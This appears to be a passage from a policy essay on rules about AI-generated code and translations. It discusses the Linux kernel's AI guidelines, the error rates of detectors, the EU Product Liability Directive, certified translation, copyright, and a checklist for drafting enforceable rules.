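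The guidelines define what counts more precisely than most bans do. They leave out spelling corrections, automatic renaming, reformatting and the completion of common boilerplate, but include a new function from a chatbot, a file that a model wrote and a person cleaned up, and a change description translated from another language. Knowing that a technical explanation went through a translation program is useful to a reviewer who has to judge it. But the EU aims to protect the public from deception, and a faithful translation doesn't threaten that aim.

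### Enforcing a ban on a ten-line patch

Suppose a project bans AI code and receives 1,000 ten-line patches a year, 900 of them from people who follow the ban. At the false positive rate that Xu and colleagues measured on eight-line blocks, a detector would wrongly flag 89 of those 900 patches, more than the 80 it might correctly flag among the other 100.

An old project can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own patches from before 2022, but many ten-line patches fix an obvious mistake in the only sensible way.

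Bans on AI-written short patches therefore work mainly because honest contributors obey them and careless ones give themselves away, by leaving a chatbot's introductory sentence in the file, submitting 30 patches in an afternoon, or being unable to answer a question about their own change. In another message in the kernel discussion, a participant similarly considers consistent enforcement impossible but finds it easy to catch people who use AI irresponsibly. Their bad work gives them away, and a project can make rules about bad work directly.

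A project can decline a patch because it is too long to review, lacks a test, or comes from someone who can't explain it. It could also limit how many unreviewed patches a newcomer may have open at once. Maintainers can apply these rules without accusing anyone of lying. If a maintainer publicly calls a contributor's ten lines AI-made with no admission or record as evidence, the project can't support that claim.

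The ban is still useful because it sets the terms for contributions. If a contributor later admits to using AI, or a log shows it, the project can remove the code without arguing about whether AI was allowed. A drafter who wants only this effect should avoid promising to detect violations.

### Rules that need no finding of authorship

Under the kernel's rules, contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. Many companies also require a second person to approve code before it enters the product, and the server records who approved it.

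Accountability rules are weakest when someone approves work without reading it. Proving that a reviewer didn't read twelve lines is about as hard as proving that a chatbot wrote them. Reviewers should have to leave something others can check, such as a test showing that the date function rejects 30 February. Review also takes time. If a model lets contributors send 1,000 more patches and each takes 20 minutes to read, the project needs another 333 hours of review. The kernel guidelines cite scarce reviewing time as the reason for asking about tools.

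The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Suppose a clinic's booking program reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and a patient is harmed by missing a treatment. The claimant can prove the defect by showing that the program misread the date. The manufacturer's liability is the same whether a programmer or a model wrote the line.

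If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. That gives companies a reason to keep design and test records, which are relevant to a defect whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a registration form that charges a customer for the wrong month remains a matter for contract law. It also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

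American immigration authorities require a translator to certify that a translation is complete and accurate, and that the translator is competent in the language. Spain appoints sworn translators, who sign and stamp their work. Neither system depends on how the translation was produced. If a certified translation of a notice read "thirteen days" where the Spanish had "treinta" (thirty), anyone who reads both languages could show the mistake, and the signature would identify who had vouched for it. A correct, signed translation produced entirely by a program harms nobody who needed only an accurate text.

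### When origin still matters

Torvalds holds that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. That isn't enough for people who need to know where a text came from even if nothing is wrong with it. For them, the rule should require a record of the text's origin at the time of writing, because they won't be able to tell from the text later.

**Licensing.** The US Copyright Office lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a work that includes AI-generated material, but expects them to identify those contributions. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux are AI-made, nobody can claim US copyright in it. Companies could then ignore its licence, the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code.

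The argument goes too far for Linux, because the project's dated history shows that most of its code is older than AI coding tools. It is a serious concern for a project that began in 2026 with mostly model-generated code. The useful record for such a project is a note with each change, stating which parts a model generated and what a person then altered. A single tag on the whole commit, like the one the kernel had, doesn't identify those parts.

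Suppose a company learns that one version of a coding model often mishandles leap years. The company could test every date check in its code with 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. This is better than searching for code the model wrote, because it also finds the same mistake in human code. Origin becomes important when the model's errors are varied or unknown, as they would be if someone had tampered with its training. The company then needs a list of every file that version wrote or edited.

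The kernel's original tag would have supported such a search because it named the model and version, but shortening it to "LLM" removed that detail. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, points out that the tag could also have been used to test Torvalds's joke that AI was to blame for an unusually large release. A count would have given only a minimum for AI use, because so many tags were missing. A company has better options than a volunteer project because its coding tools can automatically record the model's name and version in an internal log, and the company can check that log against known cases. The false Copilot trailers in VS Code showed that such checks are necessary.

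Course assessments are meant to measure what students can do. A correct date-checking function written by a chatbot gives no information about that, even if the student takes responsibility for it. The best evidence is a record of the student working, either in a supervised session or in a shared repository that everyone uses from the first line of code. Instructors can also make an oral walkthrough of the code part of every student's mark. A student who fails the walkthrough loses those marks for what the instructor saw, and nobody has to allege that they used a model.

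**Paid human translation.** A client may pay extra for a person to translate a text, perhaps for confidentiality or style, or to support the profession. A program's version could be just as accurate, but the client would still not have received what they paid for. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, also separates the two by excluding corrected machine translation from its scope.

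The contract can require the translator to deliver the project file from their translation program, which labels the origin of each sentence, and set a lower price for work that arrives without it. The client then has to prove only that the file is missing. A translator could still retype a machine's output, but that takes more work. For an 18-token notice, the price difference is unlikely to be worth a dispute.

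### A drafting checklist

1. **What harm is the rule meant to prevent?** If the harm shows in the work, as a wrong date or a mistranslated deadline does, write a rule about the work. Mention AI only if the origin itself matters, and state why.

2. **What exactly counts as AI use?** List the ordinary cases and decide each one: spellchecking, code completion, a translation program, a chatbot that repairs one line. The kernel's lists are a good model. If the drafters can't agree on a case, the people who have to obey the rule can't be expected to guess.

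3. **What has to be proved?** Separate the claims that a model produced the text, that this person used it, and that the use was forbidden. Write down what evidence would establish each. If the only evidence for the first claim would be a detector's score on twelve lines, the rule can't be enforced as written.

4. **Who has to prove it, and from which record?** Put the burden on the accuser. If the rule depends on drafts or logs, require them from everyone in advance, provide the tool that keeps them, and limit how long anyone stores them and who may look. A missing record should be a breach of its own with a small penalty, and never proof of AI use.

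5. **With what error?** Work out how many honest people the test will wrongly flag in a year. State that number in the document that adopts the rule, and measure it again when new models appear. Where nobody has measured the rate, bar the test as evidence.

6. **What can the finding lead to?** A project can decline a patch on a suspicion, and an instructor can ask a student to redo an exercise in a supervised room. Suspension, dismissal or a public accusation needs a record or an admission. Fix the likelihood ratio that each penalty requires before the first case.

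7. **What happens to the wrongly accused?** Let people keep their place, pay or commit rights until the case is over. Give them the evidence, including every test that anyone ran, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. If the accusation fails, delete it from their record, inform everyone who heard of it, restore lost marks or wages, and pay reasonable costs. A body that has to pay costs on the scale of the Newby family's will be more careful about which accusations it brings.
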